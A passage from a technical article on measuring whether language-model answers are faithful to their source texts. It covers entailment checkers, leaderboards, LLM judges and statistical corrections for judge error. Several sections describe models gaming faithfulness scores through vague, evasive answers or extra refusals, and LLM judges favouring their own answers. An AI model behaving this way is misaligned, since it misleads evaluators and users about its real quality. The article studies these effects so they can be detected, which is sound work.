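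The finer units are useful for locating errors. Across 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers, the method produced 6.3 pairs per sentence, against 4.1 claims for FActScore. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, some pairs were supported and others were not. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and their agreement was high for this kind of work (Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.78). They also found problems in 10 of 74 summaries that annotators in an earlier project, who marked individual words, had judged fully supported. On review, 7 of the 10 contained an error.

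Whether the finer units give a better overall score is less clear. On 37 pairs of news summaries, the score agreed well with people's judgments of which summary was more faithful (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.11 for the word-level labels). On 16 pairs of biographies, it did about as well as FActScore (0.71 compared with 0.67), but the sample is too small to tell which is better. The question-answer pairs also aren't perfectly atomic. In one pair that annotators marked as supported, the question is "Who was examined?" and the answer is "A man who died of measles", which combines two claims.

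### Models trained to recognize entailment

A judge can decide whether a text entails a claim, but checking thousands of answers with dozens of claims each this way is slow and expensive. The alternative is a much smaller model trained only to check entailment. Researchers originally trained entailment models on pairs of short texts, which prepared the models poorly for long documents and for claims that need several sentences of evidence.

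*MiniCheck* addresses this with artificial training data. GPT-3.5 first breaks a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it only when combined, then a document containing both. For the fact that the Aurora carried more passengers in 2024 than in 2023, each sentence could give one year's figure. Leaving out one of the sentences produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A second procedure starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time and has GPT-4 label what is still supported. Together, the two procedures produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added another 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, choosing examples that earlier models had got wrong.

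The MiniCheck paper compares checkers on ten human-labelled datasets using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker recognizes as supported and the share of unsupported claims it recognizes as unsupported. A checker that passes every claim therefore scores 50%. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Both scores are well short of reliable, and neither model exceeded 60% on one dataset, which contains experts' questions and answers from search engines. Running the test cost $0.24 for MiniCheck and $107 for GPT-4.

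The same experiments cast doubt on the first two steps of the pipeline. Splitting sentences into facts raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Rewriting sentences to stand alone changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but improved no checker's score. *FaithLens* (2025), which trained a newer checker, found that splitting helped somewhat, at the same extra cost.

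The size of the checker may explain part of the disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested checkers on whole summaries and on claims that Llama 3.3 extracted from them. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over four human-labelled datasets.

| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
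| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a later version | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Not public | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Four of the five trained checkers with under a billion parameters did better when checking individual claims, while the two larger ones did better with whole summaries. GPT-4o also did better with whole summaries, but with a different prompt, so the comparison isn't clean. A larger model can presumably keep track of several assertions at once, so splitting mostly adds opportunities for mistakes. An evaluator may still want to split, because a verdict on a whole summary doesn't show where the error is and can't be used to calculate the share of claims that are unsupported.

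MiniCheck has other limits. Its training data is all in English, and none of the ten datasets required evidence from widely separated parts of a text. It also gives no reason for a verdict, so a user who wants to know what is wrong with a sentence still has to split it into claims.

### HHEM and the Vectara leaderboard

The best-known checker of this kind is Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, which gives a text and an answer a score between 0 (unsupported) and 1 (fully supported). The first version accepted only 512 tokens (words or parts of words). *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of a later version, describes a passage about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't mention who directed or wrote it. A summary that added both names scored 0.98 with the old open model and 0.26 with the new one.

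Vectara publishes an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, and sells a stronger one, HHEM-2.3. It keeps the training data confidential, except for disclosing that the open model was trained partly on the RAGTruth training set. This should give the open model an advantage on the RAGTruth test set, yet it does badly there. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two models across ranges of article length. The open model found at most 37.7% of the hallucinated news summaries in any range, while HHEM-2.3 found at least 75.8%. Vectara has a commercial interest in that result, but the open model's modest scores in the table above are consistent with it.

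The effect of source length is less consistent. On interview transcripts longer than 4,608 characters, the open model's balanced accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 71.6% on shorter ones, while the commercial model's stayed at about 78%. Both models did better on longer transcripts of council meetings than on shorter ones. Length probably matters less than where the evidence is and what kind of error the summary contains.

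Vectara's leaderboard now uses the commercial version of HHEM. Vectara gives each language model an article and asks for a concise summary of at most 20% of the article's length. If the model can't summarize the article, it must reply with a set sentence saying so. HHEM scores each summary as a whole, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published hallucination rate is therefore an unsupported rate by answers, with refusals left out of the denominator. Vectara also publishes the share of articles summarized and the average length of the summaries.

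Both the cutoff and the treatment of refusals can make a model appear to change between versions. Suppose an old version summarizes all of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 100 of them, a rate of 10%. The new version is identical except that it refuses 60 of those 100 articles. Its rate falls to 40 out of 940, or 4.3%. Some users would call that an improvement and others would miss the 60 summaries, but the model has not become better at summarizing. Reporting the share of articles summarized alongside the hallucination rate would show the refusals, because that share fell from 100% to 94%.

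The cutoff matters if many scores fall near it. *MiniCheck* reports that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff changes little. But Vectara found that on RAGTruth questions with longer source texts, HHEM-2.1-Open gave hallucinated answers scores spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. A small change in a model's phrasing could then move many answers across the cutoff without changing their content.

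### Looking for the strongest contradiction

Checkers that read a long text in one pass can miss a contradiction in a single sentence. HallDetect, the system presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), searches for such contradictions directly. A small language model copies the claims out of the answer without correcting them. An entailment model with 435 million parameters, trained on five public entailment datasets, then compares each claim with the whole text and with the pieces produced by dividing it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, for a total of at most 31 pieces including the whole text.

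The ferry passage shows why checking against pieces of one size is not enough. The sentence about the province withdrawing its grant contradicts claim 6 most clearly when the checker reads it alone. But the year in "That autumn the operator surveyed 300 commuters" is clear only if the piece also includes the sentence before it, which mentions March 2024.

For a claim c and pieces k, the score is

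Score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

where each maximum is over all the pieces, so the strongest support and the strongest contradiction can come from different places. The paper illustrates this with a news story about a transit plan. A correct claim about the plan's cost scores 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The claim that the mayor opposed the plan scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, because one sentence describes the mayor promoting it. A claim about underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

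HallDetect scores the whole answer by multiplying the n claim scores, taking the nth root and subtracting the result from 1. A final value of 0.5 or more counts as a hallucination. If any claim scores zero or less, the final value is automatically 1, so a single contradicted claim makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, regardless of the other claims.

This method flags nearly all the bad answers, but also many good ones. On news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 52% for the same entailment model applied to the whole document at once, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. Its F1 of 0.73 to 0.77 was slightly higher than the 0.69 to 0.73 of a much cruder method that compares the summary with five alternatives. On dialogue summaries, with its best language model, it caught 94% of the unfaithful ones, but only 22%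 of its flags were correct, so it flagged more than four times as many summaries as were actually unfaithful. An auditor who reads every flagged summary may tolerate that, but an unsupported rate based on those flags would be useless.

The method has two further problems when used to compare versions. The system extracts at most ten claims per answer, so it would ignore half the claims in an answer with 20. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, claims were wrong more often near the end than near the beginning, so the ignored half may well contain more errors. The scoring rule can also hide an addition that the text neither supports nor contradicts. If such a claim scores 0.02 and two others score 0.89, the final value is 0.75 and the answer fails. If nine others score 0.89, the value is 0.39 and the answer passes with the same addition.

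Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest competitor, or measured separately how much splitting the answer and dividing the text each help. They identify pronouns as the system's main source of errors. When splitting the answer or dividing the text separates "she" from the person it refers to, the entailment model reports contradictions that aren't there.

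### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a correct answer can follow from a false step. For example, a model asked whether the province pays the Aurora a grant might write that the province withdrew the grant in 2018 and conclude that it doesn't pay one. The text supports the conclusion, but the date is wrong.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a test that checks every step of a model's answer against the supplied text. A step is faithful if each claim it introduces is either directly supported by the text or validly deduced from it. (Other researchers use "faithful reasoning" to mean that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.) Ten models answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages or reasoning about arguments from standardized exams. Human annotators labelled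 about 2,000 steps from 437 answers, with a kappa of 0.82.

Of the answers that contained at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct conclusion. This share probably doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose answers on which three automatic judges had disagreed. Even so, checking only the conclusions can miss a lot of unfaithful reasoning.

The errors also differed by task. With the Wikipedia passages, almost half of the unfaithful steps contained a claim that no passage supported, and others contradicted a passage, attached a fact to the wrong person or overlooked evidence. With the exam questions, the most common errors were conclusions stronger than the premises and misreadings of the argument. The rest reversed a logical relationship or broke a rule stated in the text. These categories are useful for detecting drift in the kind of error, but checkers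 are less accurate at assigning them than at giving a plain verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested, had an F1 of 81 for detecting unfaithful steps and 72 for naming the type of error.

Training can improve a small checker. Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50 to 71 after training on nearly 7,000 answers that several language models had labelled. Giving a checker the list of error types also helped, raising Gemma 4 31B from 69 to 77.5.

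A model can become more accurate between versions but less faithful, so tracking only correct answers can miss the decline. Pham and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models with a reward for correct answers only. The smallest became more accurate on both kinds of question, but the share of its steps that one judge considered faithful fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. The largest also became more accurate and slightly less faithful, while the middle one improved a little in both accuracy and faithfulness. When the reward also covered the faithfulness of each step, all three models improved on both measures.

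### Why longer answers look worse

The earlier calculation for an answer with 20 claims works for any number of claims. If each claim is independently supported with probability q, an answer with n claims has a probability of 1 − qⁿ of containing at least one unsupported claim.

| Claims in the answer | 2% of claims unsupported | 1% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
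| 20 | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 55.4% | 33.1% |

If the old version of a model writes 10 claims per answer and the new one writes 20, with 2% of claims unsupported in both, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim rises from 18% to 33%. If the new version also halves its error rate per claim, that share stays at 18% and doesn't reflect the improvement.

An evaluator can estimate the share of claims that are unsupported from the share of answers that contain at least one. If that share of answers is r and each answer has n claims, the estimate is 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n), which gives 2% for both versions in the first case. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and sometimes they aren't. In the measles summary, one false assumption led to errors in several claims. If errors always came in groups of four, answers with 20 claims and a 2% error rate by claim would average 0.4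 errors each, so only 10% of those answers would contain any.

Mistakes by the checker add up in the same way. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and fails an answer if it flags any claim. It will then fail 26% of faithful answers with 10 claims and 46% of those with 20. Splitting the same answer into more claims can also make it more likely to fail.

The rate by claims avoids these problems, but padding lowers it. An answer with one unsupported claim in ten has a rate of 10%. If the next version makes the same mistake and adds ten correct restatements of the document, the rate falls to 5%, though the reader still gets the same wrong information. Writing more may also make a model less faithful per claim if later claims are less reliable, as they were in the FActScore biographies. Reporting both rates with the average number of claims lets readers distinguish these cases.

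Vectara limits the length of summaries, but summaries within the limit can still vary enough in length to affect the hallucination rate. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a model that fits 10 claims into 6% of an article's length would produce a summary with at least one unsupported claim 18% of the time. A model that used 18% of the length for 30 equally reliable claims would also be within the limit, but its rate would be 45%. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer articles, and part of that increase may come from longer summaries.

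## Using a language model as the judge

An evaluator can change how a judge defines support by editing its instructions, whereas a trained checker applies the definition it learned from its training data. A large model can also read documents too long for many small checkers. Besides cost, the drawback is that a judge's error rate depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. The error rate also depends on which answers the judge reads, which is a serious problem when comparing versions.

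### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

FACTS Grounding is a good example because Jacovi and colleagues published their judges' error rates. The test has 1,719 prompts, about half public and half private. Each combines a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover fields such as finance, law and medicine. In one prompt, the document is a study of pregnancies in women over 40, and the user asks for a summary of outcomes across three kinds of complications.

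A judge reads the document, the request and the answer, then passes or fails the answer as a whole. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so the unsupported rate here is the share of answers that fail.

Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. A model's score is the share of its answers that a judge passes, averaged over the three judges. The average matters because some judges are much stricter than others. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% of its own answers, while GPT-4o passed only 76% of them. Favouritism doesn't fully explain this gap, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also passed 87% of GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o passed 72% of them.

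### Answers that evade the question

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the document is a company's annual report and the user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is faithful to the report but unhelpful, because it doesn't name any of the reasons.

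FACTS Grounding therefore also has the same three models judge whether each answer does what the user asked. If all three find major problems, the answer counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful to the supplied text.

Requiring all three judges to agree makes this check very lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled answers, and the published error rates make sense only if evasive answers are the class the judges had to detect. On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 74% and GPT-4o missed 81%. Because the judges must agree, the check can't catch more than the 19% that GPT-4o caught. The check still lowered scores by 1% to 5%, enough to swap the top two models.

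A new version could therefore score higher on faithfulness by answering more vaguely, and the second check might remove little of that gain.

### How often the judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues chose the instructions for the main check by trying seven prompts with each judge on a set of answers that people had labelled. The paper reports 402 answers in the set, but its percentages fit 406, of which 344 were grounded and 62 were not.

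Accuracy is a poor guide when so few answers are ungrounded, because a judge that passed every answer would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed 58 of the 62 ungrounded answers when the prompt asked for one verdict on the whole answer, yet it was still 84.7% accurate. When a different prompt made it label every sentence and quote its evidence, its accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it caught 42 of the 62.

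The second prompt scores higher on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. With this prompt, GPT-4o marked 101 answers as ungrounded, including 42 of the 62 that actually were. F1 for that class is 2 × 42 / (101 + 62), or 0.515. It marked the other 305 answers as grounded, including 285 of the 344 that actually were, which gives an F1 of 2 × 285 / (305 + 344), or 0.878. The average is 0.697, usually written as 69.7. A judge that marked every answer as grounded would score about 46.

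For version 2 of the test, Cheng and colleagues compared newer judges on a second, separate set of 320 labelled answers and chose two. The table shows the judges chosen for both versions and GPT-4o's result on the second set. The pass rates for the second set follow from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones.

| Judge | Labelled set | Macro-F1 | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers passed |
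|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 71.5 | 95% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 70.2 | 89% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 69.7 | 83% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 65.3 | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 65.2 | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4o (not chosen) | Version 2 | 59.7 | 88% | 71% |

The two labelled sets contain different answers, and the second seems harder, since GPT-4o scored ten points lower on it than on the first. The newer judges' lower scores therefore don't mean that they are worse.

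None of these judges is accurate enough to trust on a single answer. Of the 101 answers that GPT-4o judged ungrounded in the first set, 59 were grounded. An average over many answers can still be informative if the evaluator allows for the judge's mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The correction for label errors works for judges too. Let g be the true share of grounded answers, t the share of grounded answers that the judge passes (its true-pass rate), and f the share of ungrounded answers that it passes (its false-pass rate). The observed pass share, s, is then

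s = g × t + (1 − g) × f

and solving for g gives

g = (s − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges, with t and f estimated from a sample of answers labeled by humans.

On the first set, GPT-4o passed 83% of grounded answers (t = 0.83) and 32% of ungrounded ones (f = 0.32). Suppose 90% of the old version's answers are grounded and 80% of the new version's are. The judge would pass 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 77.9% of the old version's answers and 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 72.8% of the new version's. The pass rate would therefore drop by only about 5 points, although the share of grounded answers fell by 10.

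If t and f are the same for both versions, the formula for a change is even simpler:

true change = observed change / (t − f)

An observed change of 5 points therefore implies a true change of 5 / 0.51, or about 10 points. Averaging the three judges' scores does not reduce this understatement. Their average rates on the first set were about 0.89 and 0.45, so the average score changes by only 44% of the true change, less than GPT-4o's score does alone.

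Lee and colleagues show that the judge's raw score is also too high for models that give few grounded answers and too low for models that give many. The score is correct only when the share of grounded answers is f / (1 − t + f), where t and f are the rates at which the judge passes grounded and ungrounded answers. For GPT-4o's rates, this share is 65%. Above that, the judge wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes.

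The correction has a cost in precision, because dividing by 0.51 roughly doubles any random error in the score. There is also uncertainty about t and f themselves. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − g)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + g² × t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of ungrounded and grounded answers that people labelled. For a model with 90% of its answers grounded, with all 1,719 prompts and the first labelled set, the 95% margin of error comes to about 8 points either way. Most of that comes from the labelled set, so running more prompts would hardly reduce it.

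Having only 62 ungrounded answers limits how precisely an evaluator can measure a change. The 95% interval for t − f runs from about 0.38 to 0.63, so an observed change of 5 points could mean a true change of 8 to 13 points, even before allowing for chance in the test scores. An evaluator who wants to detect drift should therefore seek out more ungrounded answers to label, for example from weaker models. This helps only if the judge misses weaker models' errors about as often as it misses those of the versions being compared.

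The formula fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less. The defects can't be recovered from the judge's output, so someone has to read the conversations. The same paper warns against mixing units. FACTS Grounding, for instance, passes or fails whole answers, so error rates measured on single claims can't correct its scores.

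### When the judge errs differently on two versions

The factor of two depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates for both versions. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of grounded answers differs between the labelled set and the test, but they assume that the verdict depends only on whether an answer is grounded, not on which model wrote it or what kind of error it contains.

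A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not hold on another. With the version 1 prompt, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded answers in the first FACTS set and 71% in the second, a gap too large to be chance. It passed 84.7% of all answers in the second set. An evaluator who corrected that figure using the error rates from the first set would have concluded that 103% of the answers were grounded, when the true figure was 79%. One possible reason for the gap between the sets is that the second contained subtler errors.

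A similar shift between versions could hide real drift. Suppose 85% of the old version's answers are grounded and 75% of the new version's are, but the new version's errors are subtler, so the judge passes 60% of its ungrounded answers. The raw score rises from 75.4% to 77.3%. Correcting both scores with the judge's old rates shows an improvement of nearly 4 points, although the share of grounded answers fell by 10 points.

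Like human labellers, a judge can also create false drift by wrongly failing more of one version's answers than another's. The correction then enlarges the false drift. With GPT-4o's rates, it would turn a false fall of 4 points into one of 8.

In a system that retrieves its own documents, the judge's error rates can change even if the model's writing does not. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the share of errors that judges caught fell by 2 to 5 percentage points when the true source was buried among ten irrelevant documents. A new version that retrieves more pages per question could therefore appear slightly more faithful only because the judge has more to read. Showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the detection rate, so evaluators could shorten the texts for both versions if they can reliably find the relevant part.

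The judge may also share weaknesses with the model it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, notes that models of the same family often have similar training data and the same knowledge gaps. This probably matters less when the judge has the source text, but it could still affect its judgment of claims that need background knowledge to verify.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can move an estimate much further from the truth. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models showed it 33.0 points behind. The 95% interval, from 19.4 to 49.3 points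 behind, excluded the true difference. This happened because t − f was much lower for Gemma's answers (0.09) than for Qwen's (0.38).

Checking an exam answer is a different task from checking whether a text supports a claim, but the same mechanism applies to any yes-or-no judge. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a developer can't know how alike they are without comparing them.

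The obvious remedy is to label a sample of answers from each version and estimate t and f separately. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, along with the difference between them, and treating a clear difference as a warning against using shared rates. Estimating separate rates takes more labels, though, and doesn't make up for a bad judge. In the biology example, separate rates gave an interval from 63.5 points worse to 52.8 points better, which is too wide to be useful.

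A method known as PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, coped better. It starts from the human labels for the version under test and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = h + λ × (j_all − j_sample)

Here h is the share of the labelled sample that people passed, j_sample is the share of that sample that the judge passed, and j_all is the share of all answers that the judge passed. Suppose people pass 82% of a sample of 200 answers, while the judge passes 74% of the sample and 70% of the full set. The sample seems to have been slightly easier than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 82 + (70 − 74) = 78%.

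The method sets λ to minimize random error. If the judge is no better than chance, λ falls to about zero and the result depends on the human labels alone. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. When two models were almost equal on mathematics questions, PPI++ estimated a difference of about one point, while the formula with shared rates wrongly showed a clear gap of 8.9 points.

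### Showing the judge labelled examples

A better judge would need less correction. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, which shows the judge other models' answers to the same source and people's labels for those answers. For example, when the judge assesses a tenth summary of an article from *FaithBench*, it sees the other nine with their labels. The labels also mark the relevant part of the article, so the judge can see which mistakes models tend to make with that article and what people counted as a mistake.

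With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% at telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones. The same model reached 68.8% with its best plain prompt, which came from FACTS Grounding. HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara's small open checker, reached 66.7% when checking claim by claim and 52.6% when checking whole summaries. The comparison puts HHEM at a slight disadvantage because its verdicts helped to select the hard articles in *FaithBench*.

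The correction factor, t − f, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.68 for FaithJudge and 0.38 for the plain judge. If a judge's error rates are the same for both versions, an observed change of 5 points on material this hard would imply a true change of about 7 points with FaithJudge and 13 with the plain judge.

The gain is smaller on easier material. The table compares the two prompts when o3-mini is the judge. The first three rows use RAGTruth. In the *FaithBench* row, grey cases count as unsupported.

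| Task | Plain judge, balanced accuracy | FaithJudge, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from structured data | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| Answering questions from passages | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Summarizing news | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| Summarizing *FaithBench* articles | 65.2% | 77.6% |

FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order to the human labels, and the HHEM leaderboard put 16.

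The method works only for sources that already have labelled answers, so it needs a fixed test set. This matters little when comparing versions, because the inputs have to stay the same anyway. A bigger worry is that the examples come from older models. If a new version makes a kind of mistake that those models didn't make, the examples may help very little, and the correction factor measured on older answers would be too optimistic.

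Error rates also differed between models. FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 unwanted summaries. Overall, it tended to flag fewer summaries than people had labelled unwanted, most clearly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen. Even with a better judge, people therefore still need to label some answers from both versions.

### Grading how wrong an answer is

A yes-or-no verdict cannot show that an answer has gone from one error to five. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), a 2025 paper by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, tests which methods can detect such a change. They took 100 questions from Google searches, with correct answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A program paraphrased each answer, then had a language model introduce more false details at each of four further levels of corruption.

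In one answer, the United States declares independence on 4 July 1776. At the first level of corruption, the date changes to 5 August. By the last level, the year is 1781 and the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

The researchers then used Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings, to measure how consistently each method's scores fell as errors accumulated. A tau of −1 means that every further corruption lowered the score. Six language models asked to grade each answer from 1 to 5 had tau values from −0.70 to −0.86, while pipelines that split the answer into claims and checked each one had values from −0.94 to −0.96.

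The pipelines' advantage doesn't come only from better language models. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the text and a small entailment model checked it.

This result is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o detects unfaithful summaries better when it reads them whole, because the two experiments measure different abilities. The GPT-4o finding is about detecting whether an answer contains any error, while this experiment measures how well a method tracks the number of errors. A pipeline that reports the share of correct claims should do well here almost by construction, because each level corrupts more claims. A judge with only five grades will often give neighbouring levels the same one.

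The results also call for caution because all six judges were open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, far behind the best judges now available. Each method compared the answer with a correct reference answer rather than a long document, so finding the evidence was easy. Some corruptions also had little to do with the question. For example, in an answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate, the first level of corruption changes an article number in the Constitution.

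For drift, the result is still another reason to report the unsupported rate by claims as well as by answers.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

If judges prefer text from their own model, a company that uses one of its own models as the judge will overrate its products. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average, which is why they used several judges. With three judges, a bonus of about three points from one of them raises the average by only one point. Version 2 has two judges, from Google and OpenAI, so the same bonus would raise the score of a model that is also a judge by about a point and a half, but would not raise the score of a model from Anthropic.

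A study of medical questions found a much stronger effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

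A judge may rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. The study therefore compares rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the difference is +2. The average difference across all answers was +1.22 places, and all eight models tended to rank their own answers higher than the other judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by 0.09 places. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

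Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many earlier studies counted judging errors as self-preference. Those studies often counted how many times a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But a model that got a question wrong probably can't judge answers to it well either, and may choose a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

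To test whether judges really favor their own wrong answers, researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from another model and measured how the vote changed. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement. In a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even better chance. Other cases did show some real self-preference. For Qwen 2.5 32B on a test of general helpfulness, it accounted for about half of the original 22.3 points.

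Confusion alone can't easily explain the medical result. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle on average, which would help weak models and hurt strong ones, and these effects would cancel over all eight models. Instead, all eight moved their own answers up. A more likely explanation is that a model writes in the style, and includes the details, that it also rewards as a judge.

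Taste should matter less when a judge checks whether a text supports a claim than when it ranks answers by overall clinical quality, as the medical judges did. But stricter criteria don't guarantee impartiality. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and others in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

The evidence on judging support is thin but more reassuring. Besides the 3.23% in FACTS Grounding, it includes a small test with FaithJudge, in which o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each judged all three models' answers. None of them ranked itself first. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 31 of its own answers and 29 of o3-mini's to be unsupported. o3-mini judged 64 of its own answers and 52 of Gemini's to be unsupported.

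If the judge favours the old and new versions equally, the comparison suffers little because most of the bias cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The bias can distort the comparison when a company switches suppliers, or when the new version is also the judge. A bonus of 3 points for the new version alone would then look like an improvement of 6 points after the correction with GPT-4o's rates. Using a judge from an unrelated family avoids the most obvious form of this problem, and an evaluator can check for any remaining bias with human labels for both versions.

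## Tests built so that the right answer is known in advance

The methods described so far need a person or a checker to read a free answer and decide whether the text supports it. An evaluator can avoid most of that work by preparing the text and the question together. The passage about the Aurora, for example, doesn't name the captain. If the prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer, and a user asks for the captain's name, any name in the reply is invented. A program can detect that without interpreting the passage. But this works only for short answers to prepared questions, so it can't measure how often a model adds an unsupported figure to a long summary.

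### Missing, conflicting and false information

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,900 questions of three designs. In about 2,400 of them, the answer is missing from the text. For example, one text gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used public transport in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o made these items by removing the evidence for the answer from passages in ten existing reading tests, changing as little else as possible.

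In another 1,500 test items, the text contradicts itself, and the right answer is "conflict". GPT-4o rewrote a passage to support a different answer, and the researchers included both versions in the text. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other.

The remaining 1,000 are multiple-choice questions from school science, such as why a tree branch floats on water, each with a text that contradicts common knowledge. For the branch question, GPT-4o wrote an article about the magnetic properties of wood, so the right answer according to the text is that wood is magnetic.

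GPT-4o-mini checked whether each text supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowdworkers also judged the items with missing or conflicting information, by majority vote. For the science questions, a program checked that the words of the intended answer appeared in the text.

The researchers tested 18 models from 2024. This table gives the share of right answers for six of them.

| Model | Answer missing | Text contradicts itself |
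|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3 medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

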